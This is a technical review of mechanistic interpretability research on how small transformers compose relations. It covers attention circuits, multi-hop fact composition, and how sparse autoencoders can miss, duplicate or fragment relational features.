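### Removing heads and swapping slots

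Tang and colleagues removed heads and checked whether information about slots still reached later heads. When they removed the first-layer head in the table together with a similar head, information about the question's slots disappeared from the next stage. The two heads that work on the example could supply its slot information even when every other encoder head was removed, but removing either of the two disrupted this information. Removing any single head had little effect on the model's accuracy, because other heads do similar work.

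They then swapped the slots of A and B in the question, at the point where the first-layer head reads them, and left the decoder's queries unchanged. When the query was for slot 1, the output head now attended to blue instead of red. Shuffling positions at random didn't produce this shift. The edit reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 76%, a much smaller drop than would be expected if the whole answer had followed the edit. Two other decoder heads also write colours to the output, so the edit affects the main head's attention more reliably than the model's answer.

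### Does the model represent "swap"?

Linear probes identified the function no better than chance anywhere in the model. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model applies a function by rerouting tokens according to position, without representing what the function means.

The evidence for rerouting is good. The failed linear probes alone wouldn't show that the model has no representation of "swap", but the circuit can also work without one. The decoder reads the example's output one colour at a time, so no single vector has to contain the whole pattern.

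During training, the model had almost certainly seen every function pattern in the test inputs many times, with other symbols and colours. A function with two arguments and an output of two to five colours can follow only 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 60 patterns, and each training input defined two to four functions. The circuit should also work for a new pattern, since it handles each output colour separately. Leaving every swap out of the training data would test this.

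The model depends on the layout, since changing "A S B" to "S A B" reduced its accuracy to chance. Tang and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers, which handled up to five arguments and scored 96%.

### Adding numbers that attention has fetched

Tang and colleagues' model only has to copy colours from its input. Exoo and colleagues trained a model to solve problems such as "b=17, b+19" modulo 59, where it has to compute a new number instead. Its attention fetches the two numbers, and its MLP then computes the answer.

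Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the 3,481 pairs of numbers out of training, however the pairs were written. If they excluded 1 + 3, they also excluded "c=1, c+3". They also kept certain variables out of the first or second place in the sum. The trained model got 99.4% of the unseen number pairs right, and 99.6% of the sums with a variable in a place where it had not appeared in training.

Combining the two skills works because the MLP gets the same kind of input either way. For "3+4", and for "b+4" with b=3, attention gives it roughly

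$$W_{OV}\,e_3 + W_{OV}\,e_4$$

where $e_3$ and $e_4$ are the embeddings of the two numbers. When Exoo and colleagues fed such sums straight into the MLP for all pairs of numbers, it got 99.94% right. Once the MLP can add, a variable in a new place is only a problem for attention.

Unseen number pairs depend on how the MLP adds. For numbers $n$ and $m$, the input to a neuron closely matches the sum of two waves, $\cos u + \cos v$, with $u = 2\pi kn/59 + \alpha$ and $v = 2\pi km/59 + \beta$. The theoretical version of the MLP squares such sums, which produces the term

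$$2\cos u\cos v = \cos(u+v) + \cos(u-v)$$

The first part depends only on $n+m$ and repeats every 59, as addition modulo 59 requires. Neurons with different values of $k$ can therefore jointly determine the right answer, even for a pair that was not in the training data.

The model needed to train on about a quarter of all number pairs to generalize to the rest. It handled all sums of two variables only if such sums appeared in training at least a fifth as often as sums of two plain numbers.

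Generalizing to unseen combinations also took time. The model learned addition in about the first 5,000 training steps, and variable lookup appeared abruptly soon after. But the model kept failing on sums with b in second place, which it never saw in training, until around step 15,000, because attention didn't fetch b's value. A test at step 10,000 would have suggested that the two skills don't combine for b, although each worked on its own. In a second run, the model was late to solve sums with k in first place instead.

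### Attention selects and the MLP applies

An earlier study found a similar division of labour. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave transformers with MLPs a list of function names and six tokens, and the functions had to be applied to the tokens in order. Some functions replaced each token with another, and others rearranged the tokens. In a one-layer model trained on replacements, attention went to the next function's name and the token it applied to, and the right answer was readable only after the MLP.

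When the model wrote out each intermediate result, training on about 100 of the 3,125 possible sequences of five replacements was enough for it to handle nearly all the others. Even 2,000 sequences weren't enough when it had to give the final result directly.

Ramesh and colleagues explain this by the order of the layers. To compute F and then G in one pass, a model needs G in a later layer than F. Computing G and then F requires the opposite order. To handle both orders, the model may therefore have to learn copies of the same function in several layers.

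Pairs of one replacement and one rearrangement were an exception. After training on 250 of the 625 pairs, models could handle the rest, even with direct answers. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this works because one function changes what the tokens are and the other changes where they are. Tang and colleagues' circuit fits this idea, since it handles position and identity separately.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many good results with direct answers may be artifacts of benchmark design. For example, a new sequence of functions may be equivalent to one from training. In one of Ramesh and colleagues' set-ups, 3,125 sequences amounted to only 1,365 different functions.

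### Two known facts that don't combine

Models with MLPs often can't combine two facts in one forward pass, even when they can answer questions about each fact separately. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, such as who someone's friend is or when a named person was born. On two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born, they got about 1% right.

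Guo and colleagues' small model, by contrast, followed two-hop chains of facts it had never seen before, because the facts were in its input. Any layer can search the input, so the second hop can use the same labels as the first. But a fact stored in one layer's MLP is available only in that layer, so a model that finds the bridge entity in layer 7 can't look up a next fact stored in layer 3, which has already run.

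In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. On questions built from the other 5%, the bridge entity became readable only around layer 7, and the answer never became readable. Recurrent-depth transformers, which run the same layers several times, did learn to combine these facts, because every pass can use the same stored knowledge. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a plain version of this design was still far from perfectly accurate on such facts.

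### What training data repairs

Karmim and colleagues tried adding text about some of the people, using nine formats. Two-hop questions and answers that left out the bridge entity raised accuracy on new questions about these people to 54–71%. The best mixture of formats reached 76%. Text that always named the bridge entity had almost no effect on its own. For people who never appeared in the two-hop text, accuracy stayed at 1–2% in every format, even when the model had learned most of their single facts.

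Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model has to see a person in two-hop contexts before it can answer two-hop questions about them. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found an exception in an eight-layer GPT-2-like model with 200 entities. They showed the model each fact a second time with a placeholder token, which put the relation in the same position as the second relation in a two-hop question. The model then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example.

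The repair failed when they left out any of its main parts:

| Change | Two-hop accuracy on facts from outside the two-hop examples |
|---|---|
| Use the new format only for these facts | No generalization |
| Use it for only some of these facts | Partial generalization |
| Remove all two-hop examples | No generalization, even for the other facts |

The first row shows that putting a fact in the right position isn't enough. The model also seems to need facts that appear both in the new format and in two-hop examples, which link the format to the skill. In a larger version of the task, the model didn't generalize when only some of the facts used the new format.

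Another approach is to link the bridge entity's roles in the two hops. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added examples that map each bridge entity to itself, which restored two-hop answers in a simple task. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that such examples are necessary in a stylised model, because without them the vectors for the two roles stay nearly perpendicular. But these examples didn't work when Venuto and Venuto tried them in their harder task without two-hop examples.

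*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) supports the layer explanation more directly. After normal training, researchers further trained only the upper layers on single facts, using internal vectors for the entity and relation as input instead of words. Two-hop accuracy improved even though this training contained no two-hop questions.

### The 80-hop shortcut

Kohli and colleagues gave recurrent-depth models a starting entity and a list of relations, and the models had to name the last entity in the chain. At first, the models seemed able to follow very long chains. Several that were trained on up to 40 hops did well on questions with 80.

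Kohli and colleagues applied activation patching to one model as it answered a 60-hop question. Only patches near the end of the list had much effect on the answer. The model was predicting the last entity from the last few relations, and its prediction depended little on where the chain started.

This works when a relation can take different entities to the same one. Suppose a relation takes A to A, B to A and C to B. Applying it twice to any of the three gives A, so every question that ends by applying this relation twice has the answer A.

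Kohli and colleagues then made each relation a permutation, so that no two entities map to the same entity and the start of the chain always matters. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. With extra passes it could extend them to 24 hops, which is still real generalization to longer chains but far short of 80.

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, checked the intermediate steps in similar models. With permutations, one design kept the current entity at a fixed position. When they replaced that entity with one from another question, the model applied the next relation from the original question to the replacement, even at hops beyond the training range.

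On other tasks, models could answer correctly without clearly representing the early steps. One task repeatedly multiplied a number by a given factor and added 1, modulo 50. If the factor is 10, both 3 and 8 become 31, so the model can get the right answer without distinguishing them. A correct answer to a longer problem therefore doesn't show that the model followed each step unless every step affects the answer.

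### What can attention-only models show about generalization?

The attention-only results show that a model can combine new facts from its input when their parts and layout are familiar. The best example is Guo and colleagues' two-hop model. Because it hardly needs its MLPs, it is better evidence about attention-only models than Tang and colleagues' model, which nobody tested without MLPs.

The fact-lookup model provides weaker evidence. Each pair of entity and relation must have appeared many times in its training data, so only the collection of facts in each test prompt was new. Because the model stores an address as a sum, it should be able to look up "Alice works-in" even if training paired Alice only with other relations and "works-in" only with other people. Leaving some pairs out of training would test that prediction.

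These experiments don't show what attention-only models would do with facts stored in their weights, though such models could store some facts there. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that one attention layer without an MLP can answer any single-hop question if each person's embedding contains all the answers about them and each relation has its own head.

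A second hop is harder because the bridge entity isn't in the input, so the model never looks up its embedding. One of Ravfogel and colleagues' constructions avoids this problem by storing every two-hop answer in the starting entity's embedding. With 20 relations, that means 400 answers per entity. Their other construction looks up one fact per layer, but it uses wide MLPs.

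## Why might relational codes mislead methods that search for features?

The people who analysed these small models knew which variables to look for because they had designed the tasks. Nobody has a list of these variables for a large language model, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to produce one. Wattenberg and Viégas warned in 2024 that if a model composes relations, the list could include the same concept several times and omit other information. They called their arguments conjectural, but evidence from language models has since supported some of them.

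### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE computes its latents $z$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of an activation $x$ with one layer each, the encoder and the decoder:

$$z = g(W^\top x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d$$

Each column of $D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. In the simplest version, $g$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss adds a penalty of $\lambda \sum_i z_i$ to the reconstruction error. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. The columns of $D$ usually have a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

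Other versions set the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest across a batch of $n$ activations, so some activations can use more than $k$ latents and others fewer.

This training works best if each activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list, chosen more or less independently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that the encoder adds its own assumptions. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the activations that contain the concept from those that don't. TopK allows more flexible boundaries, but it assumes that every concept takes up the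 same number of dimensions.

A latent can take any value from zero up, but people often treat it as either on or off. *Order by Scale* presents its relative-magnitude code as a challenge to the view that features are binary and independent.

### Why one concept could appear twice

Suppose additive matrix binding takes its simplest form, $r = x + Ay$, and the concepts are Alice, Bob and Carol. Their vectors are the first three coordinate directions of a six-dimensional space, and $A$ moves every entry three places to the right.

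| First item | Second item | $r$ | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 and 5 |
| Bob | Alice | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 and 4 |
| Carol | Alice | (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 and 4 |
| Alice | Alice | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 and 4 |

An SAE that recovers these directions has six latents for three concepts. Latents 1 and 4 both stand for Alice, but they are perpendicular, and nothing in the list of latents connects them. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. In their general version, each of $m$ concepts appears in each role independently with probability $1/m$, and $A$ is random. The data are then sparse sums of $2m$ nearly perpendicular vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$, and a good SAE should find all of them. A list of three items would give three copies of each concept, and a binary tree with eight leaves could give eight.

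One suggestion is to look for a single linear map that pairs up many redundant features. The number of pairs matters because, for any three linearly independent vectors and any three others, there is a matrix that maps the first three to the second three. The map is good evidence only if it fits more pairs than the space has dimensions or predicts pairs that researchers left out when fitting it.

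In 2024 there were only hints of echoes in real models, such as an SAE with many "induction features" for predicted next tokens. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) provides better evidence from Qwen3-32B, a language model with MLPs. The model read 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters with one of 15 traits apiece. The paper trained a probe made of four linear classifiers, which also learned which classifier to use for each character at each point in the text. One classifier specialized in the character being described and another in the previous character. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so "brave" has different directions for the current and previous characters.

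The results only partly match the simple theory. If $A$ were a rotation, two traits that are similar in one slot would be equally similar in the other, but the correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.34. This is evidence against a single rotation, but not against other matrices, such as the low-rank ones that attention heads write through. The experiment also used labelled traits, so it shows that the model has two directions per concept, but not that an SAE would find both.

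*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gives further evidence that real models add codes together. It reports that in Qwen, Pythia and Falcon models, a code for which situation a value belongs to (such as the actual situation or one that somebody believes in) combines additively with the entity's identity.

### Why the best detector could be a poor control

Echoes could also cause trouble when researchers try to steer a model by adding a feature vector to its activations or subtracting one. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token:

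$$t_i' = t_i + A\,t_{i-1}$$

Toxic content now has two directions, $v$ for the current token and $Av$ for the previous one. Suppose researchers train a probe on the last token of each prompt, which is always a harmless word such as "the". Only the component along $Av$ varies there, so the probe learns $Av$ and may detect toxicity perfectly on these prompts.

The toxicity of the next word might still depend mostly on $v$. As a made-up example, let it be

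$$\langle t', v\rangle + 0.2\,\langle t', Av\rangle$$

with $v$ and $Av$ perpendicular and of length one. Subtracting $Av$ lowers toxicity by 0.2, while subtracting $v$ lowers it by 1. The best direction of length one is proportional to $v + 0.2Av$, about 79 degrees away from the probe's direction.

By 2024, several researchers had reported differences between the best vectors for predicting and the best vectors for steering. Wattenberg and Viégas conjectured that echoes make these differences more likely. They also noted the ordinary explanation that a probe can pick up a correlation that has no effect on the output.

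In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a language model with MLPs, about invented places and events. From layer 5 on, linear probes perfectly separated invented entities from real ones. But adding the average difference between activations for the two kinds of entity made the model refuse less and fabricate more. A second direction that detected invented entities, built from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", was about 83 degrees from the refusal direction. For output format, by contrast, a single direction could be used both to detect whether the model would wrap its answer in code markup and to stop it from doing so.

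The angle is weak evidence. The two detecting directions both worked almost perfectly, yet they were also about 83 degrees from each other, so the angle depends on which detector one builds. Galeone and colleagues also explain the gap differently, tracing it to a mechanism that copies the entity's name into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the entity is invented.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON and in plain text. The direction that best separated the cases raised the steering score from 0.132 to only 0.156, whereas an average of several probes raised it to 0.530. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also found that the best probing direction wasn't the best steering direction when both had equal side effects. However, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*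 (2025) found that directions useful for detecting concepts could also steer them, though it noted that detection and steering directions can be very different.

None of these results shows that echoes are the cause, though Bogdan and Lindsey's come closest. The previous character's trait could be read from its own slot, but Qwen didn't use that slot to answer questions such as "Is anyone in the story tall?" It did use the slot to work out who came after Alice and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. An echo can therefore be a good detector but control only some behaviours.

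An attention-only model would allow a more direct test, because $A$ would be the OV matrix of a known head. If $A$ is close to a rotation, multiplying the probe's direction by $A^\top$ turns $Av$ back into $v$. If echoes explain the gap, the new direction should steer better than the probe's original direction.

### What could stay hidden

Wattenberg and Viégas use the term "dark matter" for information that a model represents but feature searches miss. One possible source is a compressed outer product. If $\pi$ is the compression, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the amounts of each concept in the two roles, then

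$$r = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j\, \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

Every ordered pair of concepts now has its own vector, so $m$ concepts give $m^2$ vectors, and 10,000 concepts give 100 million. If each of the 10,000 appears in each role once in 10,000 activations, independently, any given pair appears once in 100 million. A billion training activations would include that pair about ten times, probably too few for an SAE to learn a latent for it. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough to find while "inspiring architecture" is too rare.

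They saw a possible sign of such pairs in earlier SAE work on a small language model. The SAE had one latent for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but apparently none for English prepositions in general. Attention layers can't easily write outer products, so this prediction matters more for models with MLPs.

Shared identifiers are another possible source of dark matter, because they can be arbitrary as long as they differ. If a model used new random vectors in every prompt, an SAE would have no recurring direction to learn. It could leave the vectors in the reconstruction error, or cover the space they occupy with several latents that have no individual meaning.

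Identifiers in language models seem more orderly than this worst case. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that linear methods could recover entity and relation indices from the attribute tokens. The codes formed a grid, and changing them changed the model's answers. A researcher with the right labels can find such a code, but an SAE has no labels. A position on a grid is also a pair of coordinates, which doesn't fit well with features that are either present or absent.

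### Why sparsity favours combinations

An SAE can also mislead when the model's own code is a plain sum. Suppose a model adds a vector for one of three colours to a vector for one of three shapes. An SAE can reconstruct every activation perfectly with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. If the vectors are perpendicular and have length one, "blue" plus "square" has length $\sqrt{2}$, so a single "blue square" latent has a sparsity penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for separate latents.

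However, an SAE needs a separate latent for each combination it learns. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, covering every combination would take 10,000 latents, instead of 200 for the individual colours and shapes. An SAE therefore has room for only the most common combinations, and larger SAEs should learn more of them.

The same pressure applies to the six latents for Alice, Bob and Carol. An SAE with room for nine latents could use one for each ordered pair. Finding a latent for every pair therefore wouldn't show that the model uses an outer product, because additive matrix binding could produce the same latents.

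### Do the data determine the features?

In 2024, researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to learn combinations of features instead of individual features. They used a toy model with four features and only two hidden dimensions. Each input contained one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and one of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The model stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as $x_1$ with $y_1$.

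Readers objected that the SAEs had no information about which axes the experimenters had in mind. In the first dataset, the two features in each input always had equal strength, so every activation was on a diagonal. The diagonals therefore described the data well, as one of the experimenters agreed.

The other datasets are more informative. This table gives the average penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, if the stored directions are perpendicular and have length one, and strengths are uniform between 0 and 1:

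| Inputs | Latents for single features | Latents for combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of equal strength | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the second row, both solutions normally need two active latents, so the combinations aren't sparser. They have a lower penalty only because it adds up the sizes of the active latents instead of counting them. In the third row, the original features have the lower penalty, but the SAEs didn't find them reliably. That looks like a failure of training rather than a result of the sparsity penalty, and it may be specific to such a tiny model. One reader pointed to a similar experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings recovered the original features perfectly.

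The echo example has a similar ambiguity if every pair has exactly one item in each role. Adding any vector $c$ to all three first-role vectors and subtracting it from all three second-role vectors leaves every sum unchanged. Wattenberg and Viégas's version avoids this because a role can be empty or contain several concepts.

### Taking latents apart

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looked for combinations in GPT-2 small, which has MLPs. Researchers inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE had missed. Others made it worse because they duplicated information it already had. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

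The researchers then trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilt each of 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

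This is good evidence that many latents in a large SAE have meaningful parts, but those parts aren't necessarily the model's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. It also rebuilds each direction as a sum, and an outer product of two concepts generally isn't a sum. A successful split therefore suggests additive combinations, and any outer products would be in the unexplained 45%.

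Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features.

The latents of one SAE aren't always independent either. In GPT-2 small and Gemma 2-2B, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found groups of latents that were active together more often than chance. In one group, the relative strengths of a "some of" latent and an "all of" latent distinguished "many of" from "almost all of", a difference that a list of active latents would miss. Such groups were smaller and rarer in larger SAEs. Clarke and colleagues suggest that finer latents are more independent, but the pressure to learn latents for combinations would have the same effect, because one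 "blue square" latent replaces two that were active together.

Sometimes the right feature to search for may be a combination of concepts. Jeong (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, presents work by Uselis and colleagues on CLIP, in which the vector for a scene is roughly a sum of one vector per object, such as "yellow square" plus "red circle". If each object vector were just a colour vector plus a shape vector, the scene would have the same vector as a red square with a yellow circle. Probes can recover the objects, so the object vectors must contain more than this sum. Splitting them into colours and shapes would lose that extra information.

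## What do sparse autoencoders recover from these small models?

Researchers have checked sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents against a known answer in two attention-only models, the fact-lookup model and the pair-copying model. In the fact-lookup model, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but their latents matched the parts of the address only loosely. In the pair-copying model, one latent tracked order through its value rather than whether it was active.

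### Scoring latents against known variables

*Investigating Relational Composition* describes two BatchTopK SAEs, each with 1,024 latents, of which eight are active on average. One reconstructs the address head's output at the commas, which contains the entity and relation. The other reconstructs the residual stream at the same commas after the first layer, when it contains both the address and the payload. The SAEs explained about 99.9% and 99.7% of the variance, respectively. According to *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, the model kept its full accuracy when it ran on SAE reconstructions. Together, the latents therefore preserve all the information the task needs, but how that information is divided among them remains an open question.

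The write-up measures this with a score called best-F1. Take one class, such as the entity Alice, and treat a latent as a detector for it. Precision $P$ is the share of the latent's activations that fall on facts about Alice. Recall $R$ is the share of facts about Alice on which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

It equals 1 only if the latent is active for every fact about Alice and for no others. Best-F1 is the highest score that any latent gets for Alice, and the average over all entities is the result for "entity":

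| Variable | Where the SAE reads | Mean best-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 0.778 |
| Answer | Residual stream | 0.958 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |

A linear probe decodes the entity and relation together from the same residual stream with 100% accuracy, so 0.195 looks like a striking failure. The write-up presents this as a small example of the dark-matter concern, but not a full case.

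### What would a perfect set of latents score?

If an address is the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, the joint score should be low, because the ideal latents are one for each entity and one for each relation, with none for a pair such as "Alice lives-in". A perfect Alice latent is active for every pair that includes Alice. In general, a latent that is always active for $n$ equally common pairs, and never for others, scores $2/(n+1)$ on any one of them. With ten relations, the Alice latent scores 2/11, or about 0.18, on "Alice lives-in". The measured score is slightly higher, at 0.195.

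This calculation depends on the number of relations, which the write-up doesn't state. Its 1,000 pairs and 100 possible answers suggest 100 entities and ten relations. With 50 entities and 20 relations, the perfect Alice latent would score only about 0.10.

A higher joint score could even mean a worse set of latents:

| When the latent is active | Score for Alice | Best score for a pair with Alice |
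|---|---|---|
| Alice with any of the ten relations | 1 | 0.18 |
| Alice with four of the ten relations | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Alice, Bob or Carol with any relation | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The latent in the middle row is a fragment of the right one, yet it doubles the joint score.

The comparison with the probe is also uneven. A probe computes 1,000 scores and picks the highest, while a latent has to identify its pair from its own value. Suppose a latent points exactly along Alice + lives-in, and all the entity and relation vectors are perpendicular and of length one. Its value is 2 for its own pair and 1 for the 108 pairs that share either the entity or the relation. If any positive value counts as active, the latent scores 0.02. With a threshold between 1 and 2, it would score 1.

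An SAE can learn such thresholds, so it could have joint latents even though the model's code is a sum, as happened on simpler data in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Whether this happens here depends heavily on how many latents the SAE has and how many it can use at once. The address-head SAE has 1,024 latents for 1,000 pairs. If it could use only one latent at a time, it would need a separate latent for nearly every pair, and the joint score should approach 1 without any change in the model. In the residual stream, a latent for each pair and each answer would take 1,100 latents, which is more than the SAE has. The joint score is therefore weak evidence about the model's code.

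### Why aren't the separate parts cleaner?

The scores for entities and relations are more worrying. Perfect latents would score 1 on both and use only 110 of the 1,024 available. An entity score of 0.585 could come from latents that are active for every fact about their entity but are right only 41% of the time, or from latents that are always right but cover only 41% of the facts.

The entity and relation scores aren't directly comparable, because a high F1 is easier to get for a common class. A latent active on every fact would score 0.18 for a relation and 0.02 for an entity.

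The sparsity setting is one likely cause. An address has two parts, but the SAE uses eight latents on average, and training encourages the use of the other six for any small improvement they can make. If those six were chosen at random, an otherwise perfect entity latent would score 0.77 and a relation latent 0.97. The measured scores are lower, so random extra latents can't fully explain them. The SAE may have learned latents that correct for particular combinations, or it may have split entities into fragments.

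But the answer also has 100 possible values, and its latents scored 0.958 with the same average of eight active. Perhaps the answer's vectors are longer than those in the address, so mistakes about the answer add more to the reconstruction error. One could check this by measuring how much each part contributes to the stream's variance.

A latent's score also depends on the threshold above which it counts as active. Suppose a latent has a value of 1 for Alice and 0.1 for nine other entities. It scores 0.18 if any positive value counts as active, but 1 if the threshold is 0.5. Scoring each latent at its best threshold would distinguish latents that mix up entities from those that respond only weakly to the wrong ones.

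Makelov and colleagues compared SAEs with feature dictionaries they built using knowledge of the task. For the lookup model, the additive fit provides an ideal dictionary of this kind, with a vector for every entity and relation. Researchers could check whether the SAE's decoder directions match these vectors.

If the directions do match, the problem may be in the encoder. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* finds a systematic gap between SAEs, which choose latents with one fixed encoder, and older methods that search for the best sparse combination for each activation. Running such a search with the SAE's own directions would show whether the encoder was failing to select the right latents.

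### A latent that measures order

The pair-copying model marks order with unequal attention weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* found a latent in one SAE trained on this model whose value tracks how much more the model attends to the first token than to the second. Its correlation with this difference was 0.807, so the latent accounts for about 65% of the variance. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004.

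A correlation is possible only if the attention difference varies from one input to another. The weights in this model therefore aren't a fixed 0.7 and 0.3, as in the simplest version of the code. Here is how a latent of this kind would look, with made-up values:

| Attention to first and second token | Difference | Latent's value | On/off reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | On |
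| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | On |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Off |

The on/off reading treats the top two rows as the same, so it loses the information the latent carries, which is how clearly the model has marked the order. Best-F1 would have the same problem if it counted every positive value as active.

Common habits in reading SAEs could hide this latent in other ways. People often label latents from the examples that activate them most, which here would show only the largest differences. The latent must also have been active on about 64% of inputs, because scaling the latent has no effect when it is zero, and doing so swapped 49.8% of all outputs and 77.8% of outputs where it was active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that such dense latents often reflect meaningful parts of a model's representation, but researchers sometimes suspect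 that they are artefacts of training and might dismiss this one.

A swap rate of about half may be close to the maximum. Suppose the model chooses between $a$ and $b$ for its first output linearly, picking $b$ when $\ell(r) > 0$. Multiplying the latent by a fixed factor adds some amount of one direction $d$ to the stored vector $r$, always with the same sign. If that sign is positive, turning "a b" into "b a" requires $\ell(d) > 0$, while the reverse requires $\ell(d) < 0$. Scaling can therefore swap only one of the two orders, which limits it to half of all inputs if both orders are equally common. For a latent that is active on 64% of inputs, this limit is about 78% of the inputs where it is active.

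The model may not read its stored vector linearly, since a later attention layer can also act on it. An easy check is whether scaling the latent ever swaps both "a b" and "b a". If it does, the latent controls something like a general order signal. If not, the latent may favour some tokens over others, and its link with the attention difference would need another explanation. Scaling other latents by a similar amount would show how many swaps come from merely disturbing the vector.

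### How much depends on size, sparsity and seed?

The fact-lookup scores come from one SAE setting at each place, and the graded-latent figures come from one SAE. Experiments elsewhere suggest that other settings could change both results.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained SAEs with 512 latents on synthetic mixtures of points from 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space. A small, fixed group of latents captured each shape best when about four were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE scattered each shape across unrelated latents, and with more, redundant latents overlapped and became less specific, which they call dilution. Using eight active latents for a two-part address could also cause dilution.

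Having too few latents is less likely to be the problem for the lookup model's SAEs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that correlated features break SAEs that are too narrow, but the lookup SAEs have about nine times as many latents as the address needs. This surplus is a better reason to expect fragments and combinations.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random seed. Paulo and Belrose found that this dependence is stronger for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity, and BatchTopK is closely related to TopK. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which has MLPs. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did.

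Removing the latents in that smaller group did little harm to the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents. But they weren't just noise, because their directions together covered much the same subspace in every run, though each run divided it into different latents. In synthetic data, too, the SAEs recovered the right subspace without recovering the individual features.

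The addresses in the lookup model occupy at most 110 dimensions of a 256-dimensional stream, so something similar could happen there. Each seed might produce its own imperfect set of entity latents, while all the sets cover the same address subspace. To test this, one could train several SAEs for each setting, with one to eight active latents and dictionaries of about 110 latents or more. If the code is a sum, the separate scores at the address head should peak around two active latents. If the scores stay near 0.6 at every setting, SAEs have a more serious problem with this code than the current results establish.

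### Reading values and finding groups

The simplest response to graded latents is to treat their values as quantities. *Order by Scale* calls for interpretability methods that account for a feature's value and how features interact at different values. The swap experiment gives this proposal some causal support. But researchers already knew about the attention difference and could compare every latent with it. When researchers don't know what to look for in a model, a list of values is harder to interpret than a list of active features.

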